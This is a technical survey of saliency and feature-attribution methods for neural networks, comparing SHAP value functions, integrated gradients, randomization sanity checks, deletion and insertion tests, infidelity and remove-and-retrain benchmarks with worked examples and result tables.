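Most software uses the straight-line path, but some variants of integrated gradients don't. Guided integrated gradients adapts the path to the model's gradients. Sarpong and Commey note that it can give different scores to two features with identical roles. Blur integrated gradients starts from a heavily blurred image and gradually sharpens it.

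### What it means for a feature to be absent

The value function causes the sharpest disagreement, because researchers disagree about which question a score should answer. Take a model that uses only *a*, so *f* = *a*, and a dataset in which *b* is an exact copy of *a*. For the input at hand both equal 1, and across the data both average 0. The calculation needs the model's output for every combination of present features:

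| Features present | Absent features replaced independently | Absent features inferred from those present |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Only *a* | 1 | 1 |
| Only *b* | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two columns differ only when *b* alone is present. With independent replacement, the software draws *a* from the whole dataset, where it averages 0. With inference, the software sets *a* to 1, the only value consistent with *b*. The Shapley values, which average each feature's contribution over the two orders in which the features can be added, are (1, 0) with independent replacement and (0.5, 0.5) with inference. Independent replacement gives what researchers call the marginal (or interventional) value function, and inference gives the conditional value function.

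Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations in 2017, but their software approximated these by replacing absent features independently. Janzing and colleagues argue that independent replacement is correct and the definition is wrong. They treat the inputs to a program as causes of its output. If someone sets *b* by hand and leaves the other inputs alone, *a* keeps its usual distribution, as independent replacement assumes. With conditional expectations, *b* scores 0.5 even though changing it never changes the output, so a non-zero score doesn't show that the model uses the feature. They wrote the paper partly to discourage researchers from trying to improve SHAP with better estimates of the conditional expectation.

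Aas and colleagues had proposed such an improvement. They want the value function to approximate the model's output for someone who knows only some of the features. If *b* is known and *a* isn't, the best guess of that output should use everything that can be inferred about *a* from *b*. The conditional expectation is the best guess under squared error. They also warn that features are rarely independent in real data, and that KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP that works with any model, can therefore give very wrong explanations even for a linear model. Their experiments support the claim that their method estimates the conditional values better. But the experiments take those values as the truth, so they can't be used to decide whether conditional values are the right ones to estimate.

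Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, also defend inference, for different reasons. They want two models that behave identically on realistic data to get identical explanations. Independent replacement doesn't guarantee this, because it also tests the models on combinations of values that never occur. For example, it can give sex a score of zero when a model gets nearly the same information from other columns.

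Frye and colleagues trained a model to predict whether survey respondents had used LSD, based on their use of ten other drugs. They then trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 possible subsets of those ten features and measured how much accuracy each feature added on average. The results agreed with the conditional Shapley values of the original model. Conditional scores are therefore more informative about which features help to predict the label than about which features a particular model uses.

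A developer who wants to know whether the code depends on a column should use independent replacement, while someone who wants to know what information a decision reflects has more reason to use inference. For tree models on tabular data, Sarpong and Commey recommend reporting independent replacement by default and discussing conditional values where the correlation is structural, as when one column is a function of another. If the budget allows, running both on a sample of predictions seems better. The choice matters little where the scores agree, and the reader can use any differences to see which correlated features to examine.

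Naming the software isn't enough either, because TreeSHAP offers different settings. One uses independent replacement, and another estimates absent features from the splits in the trees. The second may not give conditional values. Frye and colleagues found that Tree SHAP roughly tracked independent replacement, and Aas and colleagues found it potentially very inaccurate for dependent features. The record should state the setting, the reference data and, for conditional values, how the researcher estimated the missing features. That estimate usually requires a second model, which may have errors too.

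### Unrealistic inputs

Independent replacement runs the model on inputs that could never occur. In the example with the exact copy, the calculation uses *a* = 1 with *b* = 0. In a table of loan applicants, independent replacement could create a 19-year-old with 25 years at the same employer. Frye and colleagues keep some pixels of a handwritten digit and fill in the rest from other digits, and the result doesn't look like a digit. The model wasn't trained on such inputs, so its outputs on them may have little to do with its normal behaviour.

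Frye and colleagues measured how often independent replacement gives wrong explanations, using data for which they knew the correct ones. They generated 10,000 points, each with 20 noisy readings of a single hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the 1% of points that were outliers, the first five readings were centred on the opposite value. A model separated outliers from ordinary points perfectly, so a correct explanation of an outlier should give those five readings the five highest scores. Independent replacement failed this test for about a quarter of the explanations at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest. The conditional method had far fewer errors.

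The failures happened because independent replacement mixed readings from points with different hidden values. This created new outliers, which the model flagged even when the calculation had left out the five unusual readings. But the comparison somewhat favours inference, because Frye and colleagues wrote the formula that generated the data and so could infer missing readings from the exact distribution. With real data, a researcher has to estimate that distribution, and a poor estimate can also produce unrealistic inputs.

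Other saliency methods have the same problem. Occlusion, LIME and RISE run the model on partly hidden inputs, and integrated gradients with a black baseline runs it on unnaturally dim copies of a photograph. Wang and colleagues point out that when removing a feature lowers the output, it is hard to tell whether the model needed that feature or reacted to the disturbance. For example, if a grey square covers a stop sign, the output may fall because the sign is hidden or because the square is there.

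Blurring the region changes the image less abruptly than filling it with a single value. A generative model can fill it with plausible scenery, but if the region contained a sign, the model might paint another one. A record should therefore give the fill value or filling model, the size and number of the masks, and a few of the altered inputs. Readers can often tell from three or four examples whether the test was reasonable, which is much harder to judge from a phrase such as "random masking".

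The hand-built molecule networks are a rare exception, because zeroing an atom's features is equivalent to removing the atom. Matuszek and colleagues designed them so that an atom whose features are all zero can neither send nor receive information. Integrated gradients still fell short of a perfect ranking on 3 of the 14 networks with the better final step, so eliminating the error from masking does not eliminate all error.

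### Scores are not causal effects in the world

Even a correct saliency score doesn't support a causal interpretation on its own. Sarpong and Commey list three claims that applied papers have based on these scores: that a feature caused the prediction, that raising it by one unit would change the prediction by the feature's score, and that it matters more than another feature for the phenomenon itself. They argue that none of these claims follows without strong further assumptions.

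Even for a linear function, a feature's score can differ from the change in output when that feature rises by one unit. For *f* = 3*a* + *b* at (1, 4) with a zero baseline, *b* scores 4, but raising *b* by 1 raises the output by only 1.

The claim about the phenomenon doesn't follow, because a feature that causes the program's output may not cause the phenomenon itself. Suppose a model estimates the probability of flu from a patient's temperature. The temperature is a cause of the model's output, but in the patient it is an effect of the flu. Medicine that lowers the temperature would lower the model's estimate, but the patient would still have flu. Janzing and colleagues draw this distinction, and their causal argument covers only the program's inputs and output, so it doesn't depend on how the real features influence each other. On their account, it is reasonable to say that a feature caused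 the prediction, as long as the statement is about the program and the scores come from independent replacement.

Real changes also tend to alter several features at once. A loan applicant who sees a high score for "number of credit cards" might cancel the oldest card, which could also shorten the credit history and reduce the total credit limit. The model may use both of those features, and no single score includes these side effects.

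*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) introduces a method meant to account for causal relations between features. Its value function treats known features as if someone had set them, and lets the effects spread to other features. In the example with the exact copy, suppose *b* causes *a* in the world. Setting *b* to 1 then makes *a* equal 1, and the scores are (0.5, 0.5). If *a* causes *b* instead, setting *b* does not change *a*, and the scores are (1, 0).

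The data are the same in both cases, so the researcher must get the causal direction from other knowledge. A record for this method needs to state the assumed causal relations and the evidence for them. The scores still describe the model's output, not the patient's health or the borrower's ability to repay. For most other methods, a plain sentence such as "These scores show what affected the model's estimate, not what would change the outcome" would help more than a technical note.

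### From scores to colours

The final processing can reverse how a viewer interprets a map. If two features have scores of 3 and −4, a map of absolute values shows the second as brighter, even though it counts against the class. Grad-CAM avoids this by setting negative totals to zero, but then a viewer can't tell evidence against the class from no evidence. Wang and colleagues note that guided backpropagation can't identify negative influences either.

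The order of operations also matters in SmoothGrad, which adds random noise to copies of the input and averages their gradient maps to reduce speckle. If a pixel's gradient is +1 in half the copies and −1 in the other half, averaging the signed values gives 0, while averaging the absolute values gives 1. Sarpong and Commey explain that the signed average is the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the model, whereas the average of absolute values isn't the gradient of any smoothed model. The name "SmoothGrad" alone doesn't specify which average was used.

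Software often rescales each map so that its highest score gets the brightest colour. Two maps can then look equally strong even if the largest score is 0.9 in one and 0.0009 in the other. Maps being compared should share one colour scale, with numbers on it. A researcher who also clips extreme values, smooths the map or hides scores below a threshold should list these steps in order, and ideally keep the unprocessed scores.

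### Access, settings and running time

Some users can't use methods that need gradients. Boggust and colleagues interviewed a computational biologist who works with commercial models through websites, where users upload data and get a prediction back. Boggust and colleagues also compiled the requirements of 11 methods and timed each method on one photograph, using a standard image classifier (ResNet-50), one GPU and the method's default settings. They reported only the order of magnitude because the timings were noisy.

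| Method | Access to the model | Settings to record | Approximate time per map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Gradients | None | 0.01 s |
| Gradient times input | Gradients | None | 0.01 s |
| Guided backpropagation | Gradients | Underlying gradient method | 0.01 s |
| Grad-CAM | Gradients and a convolutional layer | Layer, method of enlarging the map | 0.01 s |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients | Baseline, approximation of the integral | 0.1 s |
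| SmoothGrad | Same as the method it smooths | Amount of noise, number of copies | 20 times the method it smooths |
| XRAI | Same as the underlying method; features that form regions | Division into regions, underlying method | 10 s |
| RISE | Outputs only | Fill value, how the software makes masks | 0.1 s |
| SIS | Outputs only | Replacement values, confidence threshold | Too slow to use; 10 s for a faster version |
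| LIME | Outputs only | Simpler model, how the software alters the input | 10 s |
| SHAP | Outputs only for KernelSHAP | Replacement values, fitted linear model, regularization | 10 s for KernelSHAP; 0.1 s for GradientSHAP |

Sufficient input subsets (SIS) looks for the smallest set of pixels from which the model still confidently makes the same prediction. GradientSHAP averages gradients over many baselines, so the faster SHAP time applies only to users with access to gradients.

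Differences in running time hardly matter for a single map, but they determine what is feasible for a whole dataset. One researcher in the interviews calculates statistics over every image in a dataset, which can require hundreds of thousands of maps. Computing 100,000 maps takes about 17 minutes at 0.01 seconds each, but more than 11 days at 10 seconds each.

RISE needs only the model's outputs and took about as long as integrated gradients, which doesn't fit very well with Boggust and colleagues' conclusion that no method was both model-agnostic and efficient. But the RISE timing looks doubtful. A RISE map normally takes several thousand runs of the model, and 3,000 runs in 0.1 seconds would be 30,000 images per second, which seems too fast for ResNet-50 on one GPU. The test may have used fewer masks or left out part of the computation.

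Newer methods weaken the conclusion, at least for coarse maps. AnswerMap, described in the first section, needs only the model's outputs from 16 runs. The conclusion probably still holds for detailed maps. Each run of a closed model typically gives one number about the chosen output, so separating the effects of thousands of pixels takes many runs. In contrast, a single backward pass gives a gradient for every pixel.

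A useful record includes the number of model runs a method needs, with backward passes counted separately, as well as the time in seconds. The number of runs doesn't change with faster hardware, and anyone who pays for each call to a hosted model can use it to work out the price. The time in seconds is useful if the record also lists the model, the input size and the hardware. Boggust and colleagues expect even the relative speeds of methods to change with the software, the architecture and the settings.

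### What language models add

For a classifier, the user can choose one number from a fixed list of outputs. A language model produces text, so the user first has to decide which number stands for the answer. Sarpong and Commey list several possibilities, including the raw score of a single token, the probability of the whole answer, and whether the answer is correct.

Suppose a model reads a contract and answers, "No, it ended in May." A saliency map for "No" might highlight the renewal clause, while a map for "May" might highlight a date. A map for the whole sentence mixes both with the scores for words that are there only for grammar. The record should quote the answer and mark the part the map explains.

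Since the answer can also change from run to run, a researcher can save one answer and measure how changes to the prompt affect its probability. This explains that wording, even if the model would rarely produce it again. Or they can generate many answers for each altered prompt and measure how often they are correct. This comes closer to explaining the model's usual behaviour, but it takes much more computation. Removing each of 20 passages in turn and generating 50 answers each time takes 1,000 runs. The record should include the approach used, the settings that control the randomness, and the number of answers generated.

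The unit being scored may be a word piece, a whole document or one of the worked examples that a user includes to demonstrate a task. This choice affects how much computation the map takes and what the map means. Word pieces can split a name into meaningless fragments. Scores for whole documents are easier to read, but they don't show which statement mattered. Deleting a unit can also leave an unrealistic input, such as a question about "the table above" when the table is gone. So the record should include whether the software deleted each unit, replaced it with a placeholder or substituted other text.

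The prompt often includes more than the user typed, such as the operator's instructions, earlier messages and documents that a search tool added. If a map covers only the user's question, a score of 60% for one phrase means 60% of the influence measured within the question, not 60% of everything that shaped the answer. The researcher should save the full prompt and mark which parts received scores. They should also record the exact model version, because a provider can update a hosted model without changing its name.

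## Testing whether a map depends on the model and the label

A saliency map can look much the same for a network that has learned nothing, even when the record lists every choice from the previous section. Researchers check for this with randomization tests. They scramble part of what the network learned, compute the map again for the same input and compare the two maps. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced the two versions that most later work uses or criticizes.

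### How the tests work

One test replaces the network's learned weights with random ones. In the cascading version, the researcher randomizes the output layer, computes a new map, then randomizes the next layer down as well, and continues until no learned weights remain. In the single-layer version, the researcher randomizes only one layer, to see which layers the map depends on.

In the other test, the researcher shuffles the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 may be labeled 7, and trains a new network of the same design on them. Adebayo and colleagues trained each network until it had memorized more than 95% of the shuffled labels, though it did no better than guessing on new images. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. If the maps match, they can't explain what the properly trained network learned about how images relate to labels.

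Adebayo and colleagues measured the similarity of two maps in four ways:

- Signed rank correlation orders the pixels from the most negative score to the most positive and compares the two orders. Identical orders give 1, and unrelated orders give about 0.
- Absolute rank correlation does the same after dropping the signs.
- Structural similarity (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows of the two maps.
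- The fourth measure compares the directions of the edges in each map.

They used the last two only for photographs. To calibrate the four measures, they compared gradient maps of 50 photographs with random noise, and every measure gave values very close to zero.

### Results by method

In their main experiments, Adebayo and colleagues randomized Inception v3, a network that classifies ImageNet photographs, in 17 stages. They also trained two smaller networks on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing), and used these for the label test. Guided Grad-CAM, in the table below, multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map to add fine detail.

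| Method | Random weights | Shuffled training labels | Verdict of Adebayo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Map changes | Map changes substantially | Pass |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Highlighted areas become more disconnected | Pass |
| Guided backpropagation | No change | Some change, but most of the digit stays highlighted | Fail |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Almost no change | — | Fail |
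| Gradient times input | Signs change, object's outline stays | Signs change, outline stays | Neither |
| Integrated gradients | Signs change, object's outline stays | Signs change, outline stays | Neither |

Adebayo and colleagues tested guided backpropagation on a network that estimates a child's age from a bone X-ray. The map for the trained network was virtually indistinguishable from the map for a network with completely random weights.

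Whether Grad-CAM passes also depends on the similarity measure. By structural similarity on photographs, its maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, the two methods that failed. Grad-CAM may score this high because its coarse maps contain large smooth areas that match easily.

Adebayo and colleagues also compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, an old image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness. The detector uses no model or training data, yet its output closely resembled some of the maps. A viewer could therefore mistake the outline of a bird in a saliency map for evidence that the network recognized the bird.

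### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) shows that blocking negative gradients, as guided backpropagation does, can turn the map into an approximate copy of the input.

For example, suppose a patch of two pixels has values (1, 0), and a random network has many filters of four kinds: (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Only the first two kinds respond to the patch, because the other two give negative totals, which the network sets to zero. Some of the responding filters count for the class and others against it. Guided backpropagation discards those that count against it and adds up the rest. About half of these are (1, 1) and half are (1, −1), so their sum is roughly proportional to (1, 0), the original patch. The plain gradient also subtracts the filters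 that count against the class. With random weights, the additions and subtractions roughly cancel, leaving noise.

Nie and colleagues proved that guided backpropagation approximately copies the input image in a random network with one convolutional layer and enough filters, whichever class the user asks about. For filters that cover 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, about a thousand are enough for a fairly accurate copy. They extended the argument to deeper random networks. Trained networks are harder to analyse because their filters are no longer random and may not respond to some patches. In that case, guided backpropagation would redraw only part of the image.

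### Three verdicts on integrated gradients

These results are hard to record, and three papers describe the same experiments on integrated gradients differently. Sarpong and Commey list the method as passing both tests and cite only Adebayo and colleagues. Boggust and colleagues appear to mark it as inconclusive in their comparison table. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) describes it as failing the original weight test.

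They differ mainly because the result depends on whether the researcher keeps the signs of the scores. Take *f* = 3*a* + *b* at *a* = 1, *b* = 4 again, and replace the weights 3 and 1 with random numbers from a bell curve centred on zero. With a zero baseline, integrated gradients multiplies each weight by the feature's value. By absolute value, *b* outranks *a* in about 84% of these random models because *b* is the larger input, but this falls to half when the signs are kept. Bright pixels on a dark background tend to rank high by absolute value for the same reason. In the photograph of a bird, the outline stayed visible after several stages of randomization, although the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

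The dispute began with an earlier workshop paper by Adebayo and three colleagues, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018), which concluded that random and trained networks produce similar explanations. In a note about that paper, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) defended integrated gradients, which they had helped to invent. They objected that the comparison dropped the signs of the attributions, and they also objected to how it counted black pixels.

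Black pixels always score zero with a black baseline, and they make up nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image. Suppose an image has ten pixels, eight of them black, and two networks rank the other two in opposite orders. The absolute rank correlation over all ten pixels is still 0.98, because the eight zeros match.

When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the average correlation over 50 digits dropped to about 0.4 once the output layer was randomized. A much lower correlation was unlikely, because the method multiplies its gradients by the same image each time. Multiplying one image by two different sets of random numbers produced maps with an average correlation of 0.42. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero even with the black pixels included.

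Their reply settles the numerical question for digits but leaves open what people see. Sundararajan and Taly recommend showing positive and negative scores separately. They also note that the scores add up to almost zero in a randomized network, because its output for the original class collapses. A viewer won't notice this if the software rescales every map to the full range of colours. Adebayo and colleagues doubt that such properties affect how people perceive the maps, and Sundararajan and Taly agree that the display needs more work.

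A careful entry would give the results separately:

| Item | Entry for integrated gradients |
|---|---|
| Networks and data | Inception v3 on ImageNet; small networks on MNIST and Fashion MNIST |
| Random weights, signed scores | Rank correlation falls to about 0 once the top layers are random |
| Random weights, absolute scores | Maps stay similar, and the object's outline remains visible |
| Same, MNIST without black pixels | Correlation about 0.4; multiplying one image by random numbers gives 0.42 |
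| Shuffled training labels | Signs change, but the digit's outline remains visible |
| Meaning for users | Signed scores depend on the weights; a heatmap of absolute scores can look much the same for an untrained network |

"Inconclusive" is closest to what Adebayo and colleagues reported. "Pass" is reasonable for signed scores, but that entry should specify signed scores and also cite Sundararajan and Taly. "Fail" fits only the absolute scores. A radiologist could not tell from any of the three words whether the colours on the screen include the sign.

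### When both maps should look alike

A test can also fail because the trained network and the random one respond to the same pixels. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that MNIST makes this likely. Each image shows only a digit, so a correct map could reasonably highlight it for both networks.

They therefore changed the task. In one experiment, they erased the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect which images were incomplete. The guided backpropagation map of an intact digit now differed clearly from the map for a random network. In another, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to identify the addition and another to identify the digit. For the same image, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation both highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second.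 Pairs of small photographs, such as an espresso beside a baboon, gave similar results when only the espresso determined the label.

These experiments disprove the general claim that guided backpropagation ignores the model. They are consistent with the proof by Nie and colleagues, because that proof covers random weights and a network can learn to ignore the baboon during training. But Yona and Greenfeld present example maps rather than similarity scores, and they designed tasks in which a difference would be easy to see. X-rays that each show the bones of one hand are more like MNIST than like the espresso and the baboon, so a hospital with such images still has good reason to worry about the bone-age result.

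Binder and colleagues make a related objection to the cascading test, whose early stages randomize only the top layers. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of grass, the layers above them can't respond to it either, so a faithful map should leave the grass dark before and after randomization. Strong signals also tend to survive random layers. If one group of units has ten times the activation of another group of the same size, their formula gives the weaker group only about a 3% chance of outweighing the stronger in a random neuron.

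Randomizing a layer hardly changes the output of some networks. ResNet-34, for example, has skip connections, which carry a layer's input around that layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomized one of its late layers, its scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes still correlated with the original scores. A faithful map should also have stayed similar, so a large change in the map would have counted against the saliency method.

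Randomizing every layer addresses much of this objection because no learned weights remain, but even a random convolutional network can respond differently to edges and flat areas. A record of a cascading test should therefore show how much both the network's output and the map changed at each stage.

### Noise can get the best score

A low similarity score isn't a sign of quality either. Structural similarity compares the patterns in two windows *A* and *B* with this term:

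$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

Here σ_AB is the covariance of the two windows, the other σ terms are their variances, and *C* is a small constant. Two maps of independent random noise have a covariance of about zero, so the term is also close to zero. Ranking methods by how much their maps change would therefore put a method that outputs random noise at the top.

Binder and colleagues point out that gradients in deep networks are noisy, which gives the plain gradient an unearned advantage on the weight test. In their experiments, it scored higher than guided backpropagation on that test but lower on a form of deletion test, which the next section covers. They accept that changing a model's weights should change its explanations, but they advise using the test as a pass-or-fail check, not to rank the methods that pass.

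### Switching the label being explained

A label-switching test compares saliency maps for different classes while keeping the network and image the same. Nie and colleagues ran this test on a trained VGG-16 network with a photograph of a tabby cat. The plain gradient map changed greatly between the top class and randomly chosen classes, while guided backpropagation gave almost the same map each time.

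This result is consistent with those of Yona and Greenfeld if guided backpropagation shows which parts of an image a trained network responds to, but not which parts support a particular class. The computational biologist whom Boggust and colleagues interviewed needs the second kind of information. The biologist compares maps of one antibody for several target molecules to learn which parts of the antibody matter for binding to each.

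Saliency cards mix two kinds of evidence under label sensitivity. Boggust and colleagues list two tests. One involves training on shuffled labels, which produces a different network, so a method could pass and still give identical maps for "cat" and "dog" in any one network. The other switches between fine-grained and coarse-grained labels. A card should record whether the testers retrained the network or only changed the class being explained.

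The result also depends on which classes are compared. If a model uses fur to recognize both "cat" and "dog", their maps should overlap, so a photograph that contains both animals makes a better test than one that contains only a cat. In a model with only two classes, the probability of "dog" is 1 minus the probability of "cat", so the two gradients are exact opposites. If the maps show absolute values, they are identical, and even the plain gradient would appear to fail the test.

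### Object detectors

An object detector names each object and draws a box around it, so a map can explain either the class or the position of one side of the box. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) ran the weight test on three detectors, using guided backpropagation, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad versions of both. They inspected maps from 15 photographs and scored them on six criteria, such as whether the map for the randomized detector looked like the output of an edge detector. The highest possible score was 7, and adding SmoothGrad changed none of the scores.

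| Detector | Guided backpropagation | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD512 | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

Padmanabhan and colleagues conclude that the result depends more on the detector than on the method. This is partly because guided backpropagation blocks negative values at ReLU functions, and EfficientDet-D0 has none. On that detector the method is effectively the plain gradient, so its result of 7 is not evidence of how guided backpropagation behaves on other models. With Faster R-CNN, guided backpropagation produced a checkerboard pattern, which kept the structural similarity high even as the pattern shifted across the image.

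This paper's results would also be hard to record on a card as a single word. According to its discussion of the results, all the methods pass the weight test, but according to its captions, Faster R-CNN fails, and according to its conclusion, the maps for SSD are insensitive to the weights. The conclusion also lists EfficientDet-D0 as the only detector to pass both kinds of test, although the label experiment used only a version of SSD, trained on sonar images of marine debris, and none of the methods failed there. The scores for each pair of detector and method are more useful than any of these verdicts.

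### What a pass and a fail show

A failed test has at least three possible causes. The method may ignore much of what the network learned, the trained and random networks may respond to the same parts of the image, or the similarity measure may miss a real change. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) likewise concludes that a failed weight test doesn't prove that a method is insensitive to weights in general. Signed scores, a task with a known answer and a check on the network's outputs can help separate the causes. Until someone has separated them, people shouldn't use that kind of map to debug a model on that task.

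Passing the weight test shows that a map depends on the network's weights, not just on the input and the network's design. It doesn't show that the highlighted features matter to the output. For example, a program that generated random noise seeded with the weights and the chosen label would pass every test in this section, even though its maps would be useless for identifying the features that matter.

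*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) also calls comparison with a random network a low bar. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found apparent responses using the standard analysis of the time. The paper recommends treating randomized networks as a null hypothesis, by testing whether a finding exceeds what the same analysis produces when there is nothing to find. It suggests several comparison networks, including networks with a single random block and partly trained networks, because each suits a different question.

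The record for a saliency method should include the similarity between maps from several independently randomized networks. An edge detector and pure noise are useful controls because the edge detector should fail the weight test and the noise should pass it. Without these reference values, a reader would probably take a correlation of 0.4 for integrated gradients on MNIST as a partial failure, although that is about the lowest value the method can produce.

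## Testing whether highlighted features matter to the model

Researchers usually test whether highlighted features matter to a model by altering them and measuring how the output changes. How they alter the features can determine which saliency method appears best.

### Deletion and insertion

In the deletion test, a researcher removes features in order of their scores, highest first, and records the output after each step. A good ranking makes the output fall early, so a smaller area under the output curve is better. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred input and adds the features back, highest first, so a larger area is better. Petsiuk and colleagues introduced both tests under these names.

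This example again uses *f* = 3*a* + *b* at *a* = 1, *b* = 4. The area below is calculated by joining the outputs with straight lines as the share of features removed goes from 0 to 1.

| Replacement values | Order of removal | Outputs | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* = 0, *b* = 0 | *b*, then *a* | 7, 3, 0 | 3.25 |
| *a* = 0, *b* = 0 | *a*, then *b* | 7, 4, 0 | 3.75 |
| *a* = 0, *b* = 3 | *b*, then *a* | 7, 6, 3 | 5.5 |
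| *a* = 0, *b* = 3 | *a*, then *b* | 7, 4, 3 | 4.5 |

If the deletion test replaces removed features with zeros, removing *b* first gives the better score, which favours integrated gradients with a zero baseline. If it replaces *b* with 3 instead, removing *a* first scores better, which favours integrated gradients with the baseline (0, 3). The test can't determine which baseline is right, because the researcher already chose one when choosing the replacement values.

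For images, Petsiuk and colleagues used a constant colour for deletion and a blurred starting image for insertion. Blurring a small region often fails to remove it, because a good classifier can fill in the details from the surroundings. If insertion starts from a constant canvas instead, the first pixels to appear may happen to form an oval, and the classifier may label it a balloon. Starting from a blurred image also raised every method's insertion score, so these scores aren't comparable with those from a constant canvas.

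The amount removed matters too. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) notes that researchers usually continue until they have changed every pixel, but that some stop at 3.6%, 30% or 50%. Each step requires one run of the model, so the test takes little compute.

Deletion and insertion can give conflicting results even when they use the same replacement value. Suppose a model recognizes a street from two identical signs and a shopfront. Either sign adds 0.8 to the output, the second sign adds nothing, and the shopfront adds 0.2. The best order for insertion is sign, shopfront, sign, which gives an area under the curve of 0.77. That order is the worst for deletion, where both signs should come first, because the output stays high until the second sign is removed.

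Published comparisons also show insertion and deletion ranking methods differently. In *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021), XRAI, which scores whole regions, beat integrated gradients on insertion for ImageNet photographs, 0.40 to 0.27, but did worse on deletion, where lower is better, 0.086 to 0.029. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) attributes such differences to the shape of the maps, with sharp maps doing better on deletion and spread-out maps on insertion. It prefers deletion because the altered images stay close to the original, but they do so only in the early part of the deletion curve.

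### Infidelity

Deletion and insertion use only the order of the scores. Infidelity also uses their sizes. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define it as

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi, f, x) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(I^{\top}\phi - (f(x) - f(x - I))\big)^2\Big]$$

Here *I* is a random change that the researcher subtracts from the input. The first term is the drop in output that the scores φ predict, and the second is the actual drop. Lower infidelity is better.

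The result depends on the size of the changes. On the flattening curve from the first section, the gradient at *x* = 1 is 0.034 and the integrated gradients score is 0.993. If *I* = 1, the output drops by 0.993, exactly as integrated gradients predicts, while the gradient predicts a drop of only 0.034. If *I* = 0.01, the gradient's prediction is nearly exact, but the integrated gradients score predicts a drop about 29 times too large.

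Yeh and colleagues prove a general version of this. Infidelity is minimized by the gradient for tiny changes to single features, by occlusion when the researcher sets one feature at a time to zero, and by Shapley values for a particular way of drawing sets of features. The choice of changes therefore largely determines which method scores best. With changes that removed square patches from small CIFAR-10 photographs, a method they had designed to minimize infidelity scored 2.27, against 5.78 for SHAP and 16.03 for integrated gradients. When they switched to the changes that suit Shapley values, SHAP scored best.

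A saliency method with low infidelity still needs a randomization test. On ImageNet, guided backpropagation had an infidelity of 0.15, better than the plain gradient (0.25) and integrated gradients (0.24), although it gave the same map for random weights as for trained ones in the previous section's experiments.

Infidelity also assumes that the effects of separate changes add up. For *f* = *ab* at (1, 1), setting *a*, *b* or both to zero lowers the output by 1. No pair of scores can predict all three drops. If the three changes are equally likely, the best choice is 2/3 for each feature, which still leaves an infidelity of 1/9. An infidelity above zero may therefore be due to the model rather than a fault in the map.

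Scores that already include the feature's value, such as gradient times input, need a slightly different calculation, in which the researcher adds up the scores of the removed features. Yeh and colleagues advise against comparing the two kinds of score. The test requires one model run per sampled change, so a record should state how many changes the researcher sampled and how.

### Removing features and retraining

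Deletion, insertion and infidelity all run the model on unrealistic inputs, so the output may fall because of the alteration itself rather than the loss of important features. To separate these effects, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) introduced a test called remove-and-retrain (ROAR) in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They compute a saliency map for every training and test image, replace the highest-scoring pixels with the average colour and train a new network from scratch on the altered images. If the highest-scoring pixels were informative, the new network should be less accurate.

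In a control experiment, a ResNet-50 network classified 76.68% of unaltered ImageNet photographs correctly. When a random 90% of the pixels were replaced, its accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a network retrained on similarly altered images reached 63.53%. Most of the original drop therefore came from the unfamiliarity of the images, not from lost information.

Another experiment applied the test to artificial data with 16 features, only four of which were informative. It removed features in the worst possible order, with the four informative ones last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made the bad ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy didn't fall until removal reached the informative features.

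The main experiment covered ImageNet, Food-101 (photographs of dishes) and Birdsnap (photographs of birds), with 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels removed. Hooker and colleagues evaluated 18 ways of scoring pixels. Including a variant that kept the top pixels and removed the rest, they made 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each. These are the accuracies with 90% of pixels removed, where lower is better:

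| Order of removal | ImageNet | Food-101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.53% | 68.37% | 38.12% |
| Edge detector | 65.94% | 69.58% | 44.33% |
| Plain gradient | 66.75% | 78.36% | 56.08% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20% | 80.87% | 60.30% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38% | 75.69% | 59.76% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, from gradients | 11.09% | 8.34% | 12.40% |
| VarGrad, from gradients | 10.41% | 15.69% | 9.23% |

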